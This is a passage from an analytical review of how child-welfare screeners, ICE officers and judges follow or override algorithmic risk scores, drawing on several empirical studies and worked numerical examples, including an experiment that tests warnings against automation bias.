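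The recalculated score is only what the model should have displayed. It does not use information from the call, and the outcomes it predicts depend partly on who reports a family and what the agency decides, so decisions that agree with it more closely are not necessarily better. The cases that investigators opened give some independent support for the screeners' judgement, but investigators can see the same family history and may react to it in the same way.

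Screeners were much worse at resisting scores that were too high. After the same adjustments, Cheng and Chouldechova found that screeners investigated overscored families only about 4 percentage points less often than correctly scored ones. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that screeners did little to correct high scores, except in the top band.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger, and that scores that are too high may be harder to spot. The errors may also have differed in size, since reading real entries as zero would mostly lower scores, sometimes by a lot, whereas other causes may have raised them by only a point or two. Whatever the reason, there is much stronger evidence that screeners catch errors of omission than that they catch errors of commission.

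### New and experienced screeners

Fogliato and colleagues thought screeners did well partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed, and asked whether later recruits would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with records of 76 screeners from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's launch, and as junior if they started after the launch and handled at least 300.

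| Screeners | Number | Share of reports | Rise in chance of investigation for each extra point of score | Rise when the displayed score was too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 41% | 0.8 points | 14 points |
| Junior | 16 | 34% | 1.1 points | 15 points |
| Temporary | 49 | 25% | 0.7 points | 14 points |

*The last column covers reports without the mandatory label. Both columns of rises are adjusted for the details of the report.*

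Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. A report that displayed a 20 was more likely to be investigated than a similar report that displayed a 1, by about 15 percentage points with a senior screener and 21 with a junior one. Yet junior screeners made up for scores that were too low just as well as senior ones. Experience working without the tool therefore does not seem necessary for catching these errors, although junior screeners worked alongside senior colleagues and may have learned from them.

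Senior screeners also investigated more often. At a displayed score of 13, close to the average, junior screeners were about 6 percentage points less likely than senior screeners to investigate similar reports. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the difference. The records do not include what happened to the children, so neither group's choices can be called more accurate.

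Temporary staff followed the score about as closely as senior screeners did, so inexperience alone may not explain deference. Perhaps temporary staff used the score too rarely to get into the habit of following it.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where teams rather than single screeners decide which reports to investigate. Each team has a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who get one hour for up to four reports. In December 2021, the county gave teams the same kind of score as in the Colorado child-protection trial. Because of a software limitation, the score could appear in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

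The paper describes its method as difference-in-differences, a standard way of separating the effect of a change from differences that were already there:

Effect = (morning rate − afternoon rate after the launch) − (morning rate − afternoon rate before the launch)

After the launch, morning teams sent 48% of children for some kind of investigation and afternoon teams 37%, a difference of 11 points. If the difference was also 11 points before the launch, the score changed nothing, but if it was 15 points, the score reduced investigations by 4 points. The county's time stamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions in the earlier period. Haim and Vaithianathan state in their discussion that this ruled out a difference-in-differences estimate, which contradicts their abstract. They instead adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the details of each report.

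Their data contain about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child on one report. The main estimates use far fewer because many records did not identify the supervisor. The figures below are sums of the paper's regression estimates, with all its adjustments included.

| Risk band | Teams that used the score (6,845 observations) | Teams that could see the score (22,792 observations) |
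|---|---|---|
| Very low | −2 points | −4 points |
| Low | −9 points | −4 points |
| Medium | −9 points | −2 points |
| High | −4 points | +5 points |
| Very high | −2 points | +2 points |

*Change in the share of children whom teams sent for investigation*

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and did not increase them for high-risk ones. The first column fits that conclusion, but supervisors chose whether to consult the score and may have done so for particular kinds of report. In the second column, which avoids this problem, the score shifted investigations towards high-risk families as well as away from low-risk ones. The change was 8.5 points more positive in the high band than in the very low band, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

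The county investigates families either formally, which can put a parent on a state register and bar them from some jobs, or informally, without a formal finding. The paper also reports that the score moved lower-risk families to informal investigations, but the regression estimates do not support this claim. For very-low-risk families, use of the score was associated with a 6-point rise in formal investigations and an 8-point fall in informal ones.

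The colour of the display may itself have affected decisions. Reports just inside the "very high" band, where the display changed from orange to red, were more likely to lead to an investigation than reports just below it. Crossing the other boundaries made little difference, except that investigations unexpectedly fell at the lowest one. The increase is consistent with Albright's finding that a recommendation can influence officials beyond the risk level behind it, but the evidence is weak because the increase appeared at only one of the four boundaries.

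The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned what they could from the score, or learned to disregard it. The model's predictions may also have become less accurate as the pandemic changed who reported families and why. Learning from the score would also shrink the measured effect, because caseworkers joined teams to suit their own timetables and could use in the afternoon what they had learned from the score that morning. The researchers think such carryover is unlikely, since staff attended only a few sessions a month.

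The estimates are good evidence that the score did not greatly change the teams' decisions, but they are too fragile to show how much it changed them or for which families.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports soon after the county introduced a risk-scoring tool. As part of a larger trial, the county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal from home within two years, compared with 35% for those scoring 20.

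Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, discussed what to do, and only then looked up the score, if they had access to it. This order probably greatly affected what followed.

When the score matched the team's view, they noted this and went on to the next report. They tended to dismiss scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores useless. Each score came with the percentage of children likely to be removed, which could have given a middling score a clear meaning, but the teams discussed only the score itself. No team set a threshold for visits, such as a 10% chance of removal.

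They paid more attention to very high and very low scores. If one of these contradicted their view, they usually explained why the score was wrong. Their explanations fell into three groups.

- **Too much weight on the past.** A family with no record would get a low score however serious the new allegation, and a long record would raise the score even if the agency had already dealt with the problem. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old.
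- **Too much weight on particular risks.** Caseworkers suspected that any mention of alcohol raised the score. They themselves cared whether the drinking endangered the child, for instance because a parent drove while drunk.
- **Missing context.** The score did not reflect whether the caller was trustworthy, whether a counsellor was already helping, or whether the child was now living with somebody else.

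Much of this criticism was sound, because the model used 460 items of historical data and nothing from the current report. Some of it was mistaken, as when caseworkers attributed high or low scores to parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. They had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not understand the scores.

The caseworkers were also selective about which scores they questioned. Eiermann and colleagues found no discussion in which a team questioned a score that agreed with its own judgment. But the reasons caseworkers gave for doubting a low score when they wanted to investigate could also make a low score wrong when they wanted to close a report. This form of selective adherence could make a team more confident in its mistakes without changing any decision.

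Only two of the decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but saw a score of 16 and reconsidered cuts that nobody could explain. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse, and a caseworker contacted the colleagues who were already investigating the family. In both cases, the score led people to reconsider evidence they had set aside too easily, which is a good use of a prediction. The transcripts do not show whether either child was in danger.

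A statistical test found no link between the scores and the teams' decisions, but with only 207 reports it could have missed a moderate one. The cameras may also have encouraged caseworkers to explain themselves more than usual, and the tool was new to them. Eiermann and colleagues report that, in the larger trial, access to the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families but no more likely to close low-risk reports. This is nearly the reverse of Haim and Vaithianathan's main conclusion, but it resembles their estimates for teams that could see the score.

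### Racial gaps in screening

Black children were on about 40% of the reports in Cheng and Chouldechova's data, although Black people make up about 13% of Allegheny County's residents. A score built from past contact with public agencies could repeat that imbalance. Screeners who depart from the score could correct the imbalance or add to it, and researchers who have studied the county's tool disagree about which has happened.

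The study described in the GroupLens post, published in 2022 by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, drew partly on interviews with screeners. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises it as finding that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding wrong ones. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center cites a study in which the tool, acting alone and selecting a similar share of calls, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children.

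Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the tool itself reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations, case openings and removals from home. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published a revised version of the paper in July 2026.

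The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with screeners who did not have it. In an invented example, the gap in investigation rates was 14 points before the tool, would be 20 points if the tool decided alone, and is 10 points when screeners use it. The screeners have then halved the gap the tool would produce alone, and the tool has cut the screeners' earlier gap by 4 points. An agency deciding whether to give screeners a score needs the comparison with screeners who lack the tool, while one considering automatic decisions needs the comparison with the tool alone.

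Other evidence suggests that the tool had a small effect. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the launch, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes an evaluation that found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes and reported that part of the early gain in accuracy later disappeared. Stapleton told Pulitzer Center reporters that the tool was not reducing the impact on Black families.

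The dispute is partly about the researchers' roles. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan co-wrote the 2017 report on how the Allegheny models were developed, so they were assessing a tool they had helped to build. Their result could still be correct, but a replication by researchers who had not worked on the tool would be stronger evidence.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether screeners treated Black and white families differently at the same score. During the fault, screeners' investigation rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children with the same displayed score. That gap almost vanished when the researchers accounted for which scores were wrong, because white families' scores were more often too high. After the county repaired the fault, the gap at equal scores was 5.5 percentage points, but it fell to 0.7 when the researchers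 adjusted for the details of the report.

This is reasonable evidence that screeners did not use race directly, but it does not show that the process is fair, because the details used in the adjustment, such as the number of allegations in a report, may reflect biased reporting. Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that race may affect decisions in such ways.

The size of the gap also doesn't show whether the right children got help. The closest evidence on this is Grimon and Mills's finding that the gap in investigations narrowed among low-risk children, who are least likely to need an investigation.

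### Why these workers deferred less than expected

In most research on automation bias, people monitor a system and can check its output against a fact, such as a gauge reading in a cockpit. Fogliato and colleagues point out that algorithm aversion is more common when people predict behaviour. A child-protection score forecasts an event that may never happen, and the screener has no instrument to check the forecast against. Besides risk, screeners have to weigh the law, the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the same family, so they may depart from the score without distrusting it.

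Checking also took these workers little extra effort. Allegheny screeners already had the caller's account and the database open for their work, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers who accepted wrong chatbot suggestions were not allowed to look anything up. The Allegheny tool showed a number without the entries it was based on. Fogliato and colleagues think a summary of those entries might have helped screeners find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the database. If screeners had relied on the summary alone, a false zero that made the model's score wrong could just as easily have misled them.

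The workers had usually formed a view, or at least heard the caller's account, before they saw the score. Douglas County required its teams to discuss the report first, and Berger and colleagues found that people tend to keep their first answers. In a team, a caseworker who wants to follow the score also has to persuade colleagues who have just agreed on something else. Haim and Vaithianathan think group discussion makes a tool less likely to determine the decision.

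A score is easier to set aside than an instruction. When a county turned the score into something like a recommendation, as Allegheny did with its mandatory label, investigations of the families concerned increased. Even then, supervisors could approve exceptions and often did.

Fear of missing a child in danger may explain why screeners deferred unevenly. Like bail judges, they probably face more blame for leaving a dangerous case alone than for intervening in a safe one. This would make errors of omission rarer and errors of commission more common, which matches how screeners handled wrong scores. It would also explain why both changes of mind in Douglas County were towards doing more.

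Teams that defer less to the score do not always make better decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did, so some teams may have ignored good advice. But removal is itself a decision by the authorities, and a team also has to judge whether the current report describes abuse or neglect, which the score does not measure.

These habits may not last, because child-welfare agencies lose staff quickly and Allegheny's newer screeners already followed the score more closely than colleagues who had worked without it. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to find ways to preserve experienced screeners' knowledge before those screeners leave.

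## Immigration detention and bail: overriding a risk score

Allegheny County staff declined to investigate about a third of the families that their software labelled for mandatory investigation. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) almost always follow their software when it recommends detention. The two agencies do different work with different tools, so this contrast alone explains little. But in 2017 ICE changed its tool's advice overnight, which lets researchers measure how much the advice affects officers' decisions.

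### The change of June 2017

ICE officers decide whether to hold an immigrant in detention or release them, either outright or on bond. Like bail judges, they consider whether the person might disappear or be dangerous. A program scores the case and makes a recommendation. Until 5 June 2017, it could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) examines what happened when ICE removed release from the options.

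ICE also made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. From then on, it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

The sudden change created a natural experiment, because the people whom officers assessed just after 5 June presumably resembled those they assessed just before. If ICE had been growing stricter for other reasons, release rates would have drifted down over the months, whereas an effect of the software should appear as a sudden drop on the day. Hausman found such a drop in the chance of release, from around 10% to around 5%.

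ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores and its recommendations on the same day, so Hausman cannot tell how much each change contributed to the drop in releases. He can attribute the drop only to the software update as a whole. Albright raises the same problem when comparing Hausman's result with her own from Kentucky.

Hausman found that officers overrode the tool's recommendations only slightly more often after the change, and that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Before the change, a recommendation to detain at least meant that the tool had not put the person in its release group. Afterwards almost everyone got the same recommendation, so it provided very little information about any individual. An officer who gave it only the weight it deserved would have overridden it much more often.

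These results show strong deference, but they are weaker evidence of automation bias. Hausman measured decisions, so his figures do not show how many of the additional detainees would have attended their hearings and harmed nobody. Officers may also have read the new software as an instruction, and an officer who knowingly carries out a stricter policy is not overestimating a tool's reliability. Hausman describes the update as a policy decision that ICE carried out through its software, and he argues that agencies should make such changes openly.

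### Why officers almost never overrode advice to detain

When the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that advice well over half the time, but they almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no setting in which judges have followed advice to detain so completely. He suggests the reason may be that ICE officers lack decisional independence, since they answer to supervisors and judges mostly do not. He cites research on a New York police rule that required more paperwork for street stops, after which officers made fewer stops and found contraband more often.

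Independence can also vary within one profession. Angelova and colleagues found that elected judges were more likely to follow advice to detain just before an election.

Subordinates who followed the tool out of caution should have followed its advice to release people as well as its advice to detain them, but ICE officers readily rejected advice to release. A lack of independence therefore explains the whole pattern only if officers also believed that their superiors preferred detention. Supervisors became more likely to reverse releases after June 2017, which supports that belief.

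The release recommendation seems to have made officers willing to release some immigrants, perhaps because it offered the reputational cover that Albright describes. If officers' own preferences had settled every case, removing the recommendation would have changed little, but releases fell by half. Officers may still have favoured detention themselves, which would explain both override rates without any pressure from above.

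The law may also account for some of the near-zero rate. It requires ICE to detain certain immigrants, and officers cannot override advice to detain someone they have no power to release.

Officers may also have rarely disagreed because the tool referred doubtful cases to supervisors and made recommendations only on clear ones. This explanation fits the period before June 2017 better than the period after. Once referrals fell by two-thirds, many formerly doubtful cases must have come with a plain recommendation to detain, and officers still rarely objected.

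A better test of the independence explanation would be to give the same tool and the same cases to officials with and without job protection. The existing comparison is between ICE officers and judges who used other tools to decide other kinds of cases.

### Felony sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for judges who sentence people for nonviolent felonies such as drug offences, theft and fraud. The score predicts whether the person will have a new felony conviction within three years. The tool recommends diversion, a punishment such as probation in place of jail or prison, for people who score below a cut-off. According to Hausman's summary of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), which examined the tool's effects, judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of the recommendations against it.

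Judges still took the score into account. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compare defendants just above and just below the cut-off, whose risk was almost the same. Those above it received sentences about 1.75 months longer, when the average sentence was under 11 months.

The estimate of the overall effect comes from comparing changes in sentencing for defendants who were eligible for the score with changes for other people convicted of felonies at the same time. The data cover about 64,600 cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

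| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before the tool | Change with the tool | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence of jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Length of sentence | – | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

Virginia told judges that the tool was meant to lower the prison population, according to an abstract in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). Nothing in the table suggests that it did, and chance could explain all three changes. When Stevenson and Doleac widened the data to six or eight years, reoffending rose by about one point, just enough to be statistically significant. This is good evidence that the tool did not reduce reoffending much, but only weak evidence that the tool increased it.

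Judges' overrides are part of the reason, and so is the tool's weak ability to tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. It scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that used more information and scored only 0.59. They consider that close to the best possible score for these defendants, so they regard Virginia's tool as sound. Other risk tools often score higher, and Stevenson and Doleac expect this is because Virginia's tool ranks only people with similar, minor offences.

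They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the tool strictly. The effect on incarceration depended on the sentence attached to each recommendation. If every low-risk defendant had avoided incarceration, the share of eligible defendants in jail or prison would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. In a milder version, low-risk defendants still got 12 months in jail if sentencing guidelines called for prison, and the share fell by about 7 points. When the simulation also gave high-risk defendants the average sentence that judges imposed on similar people, the share rose by about 5 points. Anyone who says that judges "should have followed the algorithm" therefore needs to specify which sentences that would mean.

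### Which defendants judges treated differently

The judges' departures from the tool favored young defendants, who received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The 2019 working-paper version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* notes that judges did this despite young people's high risk of reoffending, and that they appeared to use the scores less over time.

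Leniency towards the young looks like an error only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent future crime. A judge may think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, or has more to lose from prison. The published paper interprets the departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. Rambjer similarly concluded that Swedish employment caseworkers' overrides served aims that the algorithm did not measure.

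The same analysis found that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. No plausible sentencing aim justifies that gap, although details missing from the data, such as the quality of the defence, could account for part of it. Several versions of the analysis in the appendix compare how sentences for Black and other defendants changed when Virginia adopted the tool. None finds a clear difference between the groups, so the appendix does not show that the tool created the gap.

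### Kentucky's recommendations and the question of blame

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In the period Albright studied, a court employee interviewed each defendant, calculated a score from 0 to 24 and telephoned a judge within a day of booking. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), and decided in a few minutes.

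In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a court employee a reason as short as "flight risk".

The scoring formula stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. If recommendations protect judges from blame, judges should become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treat high-risk ones as before.

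That pattern appeared in the data, which cover about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that share rose by about 15 points, with no similar increase in high-risk cases.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing "low risk" for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the label by comparing leniency on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio implies that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases.

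She then compared cases on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops. After the law, crossing that boundary made a difference of 12.7 points. Before the law it had made a difference of 6.5 points, which reflected the label and the defendants' records. The recommendation accounts for most of the remaining 6.2 points:

Effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − (0.2 × effect of the label)

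The 0.2 is the share of cases in which judges had not previously used the label. The label's effect could be anywhere from 0 to 8.1 points, so the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Of defendants just above the boundary, 16% avoided money bail, so the recommendation increased that share by 30% to 40%.

In a second check, Albright examined misdemeanour cases in which the defendant had no risk factors. Judges could have learned almost nothing from being told that these people were low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

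The results are strong evidence that a recommendation changes decisions even when it adds no information about the defendant. They support the blame explanation less directly, because nobody recorded what judges feared. The recommendation came from a statute, and judges may have followed it as the legislature's view of what bail is for. The duty to give a reason may also have changed some close decisions, even if a couple of words were enough to satisfy it. Like the blame explanation, either would account for more leniency without any new information. A larger effect among judges with more to lose from bad publicity would favour the blame explanation over the alternatives.

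Albright studied bail decisions but did not measure whether the defendants who avoided money bail missed court or committed crimes, so the results do not show whether Kentucky's judges became more accurate.

### Which judges' overrides beat the algorithm

The most direct evidence on whether overrides improve accuracy comes from a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. Researchers can therefore judge overrides there by their results, which is harder in Virginia, where a judge who departs from a risk score may be pursuing another legitimate aim.

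Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. The advice still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

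A judge can override an algorithm because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate disagreement about risk, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Effect of overrides = misconduct among the people the judge released − misconduct if the algorithm had chosen the same number

In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them (17.5%) miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 people with the lowest scores, 12 (15%) would have done so. The judge's overrides therefore raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. If a stricter judge releases only 60 people, and their misconduct rate is the same as it would have been for the algorithm's 60, that judge's overrides do not raise misconduct by this measure.

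The second figure in the formula is hard to estimate because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved. The city assigns judges to shifts more or less at random, so they see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group.

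On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a plausible range of about 41% to 97%.

The researchers also conclude that the city could have had less misconduct per person released by releasing everyone. They estimate a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with 15.9% among those whom judges did release. The plausible range for the first figure is about 12.7% to 16.7%, so the difference could be chance. The evidence for the gap between the judges and the algorithm is stronger. That gap remained when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes, and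 when they extended the line less far.

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The individual estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably, so the researchers formed a "high-skill" group from every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. This generous definition probably includes some judges whose overrides did harm.

With that caution, the two groups differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

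The less skilled judges gave too much weight to weak signals, such as an out-of-state address. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after police arrested one of their previous defendants for a serious violent crime. They set money bail more often than the more skilled judges, who were more likely to require treatment for drug use or counselling for mental-health problems. In a survey, the more skilled judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

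Hearings contributed little to these differences. The city's judges generally decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. Hearing officers who take testimony work very differently, so these results may not apply to them.

### Comparing override rates

In this table, an override towards leniency is a milder decision than the tool advised, and an override towards severity is a harsher one. A blank cell means the study did not measure the item.

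| Setting | Official | Override rate towards leniency | Override rate towards severity | Did overrides improve accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration detention before June 2017 (Hausman) | ICE officer | Almost zero | Well over half | |
| Immigration detention after June 2017 (Hausman) | ICE officer | Slightly higher | No advice to release | |
| Felony sentencing, Virginia (Stevenson and Doleac) | Judge | 27% | 57% | |
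| Bail, Kentucky, after June 2011 (Albright) | Judge | No advice for high-risk cases | About 54% | |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Judge | 54% | 12% | No, for about 90% of judges |

The Kentucky figure is calculated from two others. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The law added about 15 points, so judges still departed from the advice in roughly 54% of these cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, put the median Kentucky judge's rate of departure at about two-thirds. The median judge's rate can differ from the share of all cases, and the two studies may not cover the same cases.

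Kentucky's law measurably changed judges' decisions, even though they still disagreed with the tool's recommendation in 54% of cases. If the recommendation had existed before June 2011, they would have disagreed with it in 69% of cases, and the drop to 54% is a better measure of its influence than the 54% itself. Ranking the officials by these numbers would therefore wrongly suggest that Kentucky's judges were the least influenced by their tool. Agreement can also overstate a tool's influence, since the judge in the Dane County trial matched 70% of the recommendations without having seen them.

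The override rate also depends on where the designers put the cut-off. Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency for everyone with a score below 14, about 90% of defendants, when judges had been lenient with only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A judge who agreed entirely with the tool about who is riskier, and spared the 32 lowest-risk defendants in every 100 from money bail, would override almost nothing with a cut-off of 4. If the cut-off were 14, the same judge making the same decisions would override 58 of the 90 lenient recommendations, or 64%.

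Studies also define overrides differently. In Kentucky, a judge who set money bail against a lenient recommendation was counted as overriding it, even if the defendant paid the same day. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who paid bail as released, so the judge had followed a recommendation to release them. Their published totals allow a rough conversion. About 31% of all defendants in the city were released on money bail. At most 9% of all defendants were released this way after the tool had advised detention, so at least 22% were released this way after it had recommended release. They make up at least a quarter of all defendants with a release recommendation. Under the Kentucky definition, the city's rate of overrides towards severity would be at least 38%, not 12%.

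Some tools make no recommendation in difficult cases, which leaves officials nothing to disagree with. ICE's program sent some of these cases to a supervisor, whereas Virginia's judges received a recommendation on every eligible defendant. ICE supervisors could also reverse an officer's decision to release someone, so the rate at which officers disagreed with the tool differs from the rate at which the agency did.

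Override rates are also a poor way to judge individual officials. In the mid-Atlantic city, the more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, so a supervisor could not have told them apart by counting overrides.

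## Whether training, warnings and changes in procedure help

Telling staff that a tool makes mistakes will probably lead them to override it more often, but their decisions will improve only if more of the recommendations they stop following are wrong than right. A good test of a remedy therefore counts how often people accept wrong advice and how often they accept right advice, with and without the remedy. Separate counts also matter because, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* points out, an average gain can hide rare but severe failures. Most experiments on remedies fall short of this standard, and their participants were more often students or lay people than officials.

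### How a warning can lower accuracy

The adjudicator in the first section's invented example disagreed with a tool on 50 of 200 claims. The tool was right on 30 of the 50 and the adjudicator on 20. Suppose a warning makes the adjudicator 20 percentage points less likely to switch to the tool's answer, whether or not the tool is right.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (30 chances) | 24 | 18 |
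| Switches to wrong advice (20 chances) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (200 claims) | 172 | 170 |

The warning prevents four errors of commission but causes six bad overrides. A warning that makes people equally wary of all advice raises accuracy only if they are right more often than the tool when they disagree with it. Here the tool is right in three of every five disagreements, so to raise accuracy the warning would have to cut acceptance of wrong advice by more than 1.5 times as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice.

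Most bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A general warning against relying on the algorithm would probably have made their decisions worse, unless it also made them better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

### A warning tested on student recruiters

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning with 93 people, 90% of them full-time students. The participants played recruiters and had up to ten minutes for each of two jobs to pick the five best of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

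Everyone read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. Another read that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Description only (28 people) | Warned of errors (33) | Told they were responsible (32) |
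|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warned group checked more but did not make better choices. For the second job, they spent some of the extra time on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where none of the planted mistakes was visible.

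Even the effect on checking is inconsistent. Kupfer and colleagues compared the groups on 18 measures of time, clicks and pages, and the warned group differed significantly from the control group on four. Three of those four concerned reading the transcripts. In their figures, the warned group spent about half as long as the control group on the main profile pages for the first job, although they write that all the measures tended to rise.

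The experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants. If the reading caused the better choices, opening seven more pages would have added about 0.25 suitable applicants to a person's choices. The warned group chose 0.29 more suitable applicants for the first job, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than half an applicant. The task was also easy, since every group averaged more than four out of five.

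The score is the number of suitable applicants chosen. It does not show whether a mistake came from trusting an inflated rating or rejecting a sound one, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning also reduced trust in correct advice.

Warned participants were more satisfied with their decisions, though two of the four questions measuring satisfaction asked how thoroughly they had checked. A manager who surveyed staff after a similar briefing would probably conclude that the briefing had worked.

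The warning did not specify which mistakes to look for. A more specific one, such as "The dashboard may not recognise older academic titles", might have led people to notice the underrated applicant. The written warning about racial bias in COMPAS scores was similarly general, and it also left accuracy unchanged.

### Practice on the tool's own mistakes

Staff may learn more from encountering a tool's errors than from reading that it makes them. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had encountered a system's failures went on to check it more. They suggest that organisations plant errors in the tool and tell staff when they miss one.

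Staff may not get this practice from ordinary work. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn and colleagues' study of military cadets, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A benefits adjudicator whose tool is right 98 times in 100 may go weeks without encountering a mistake.

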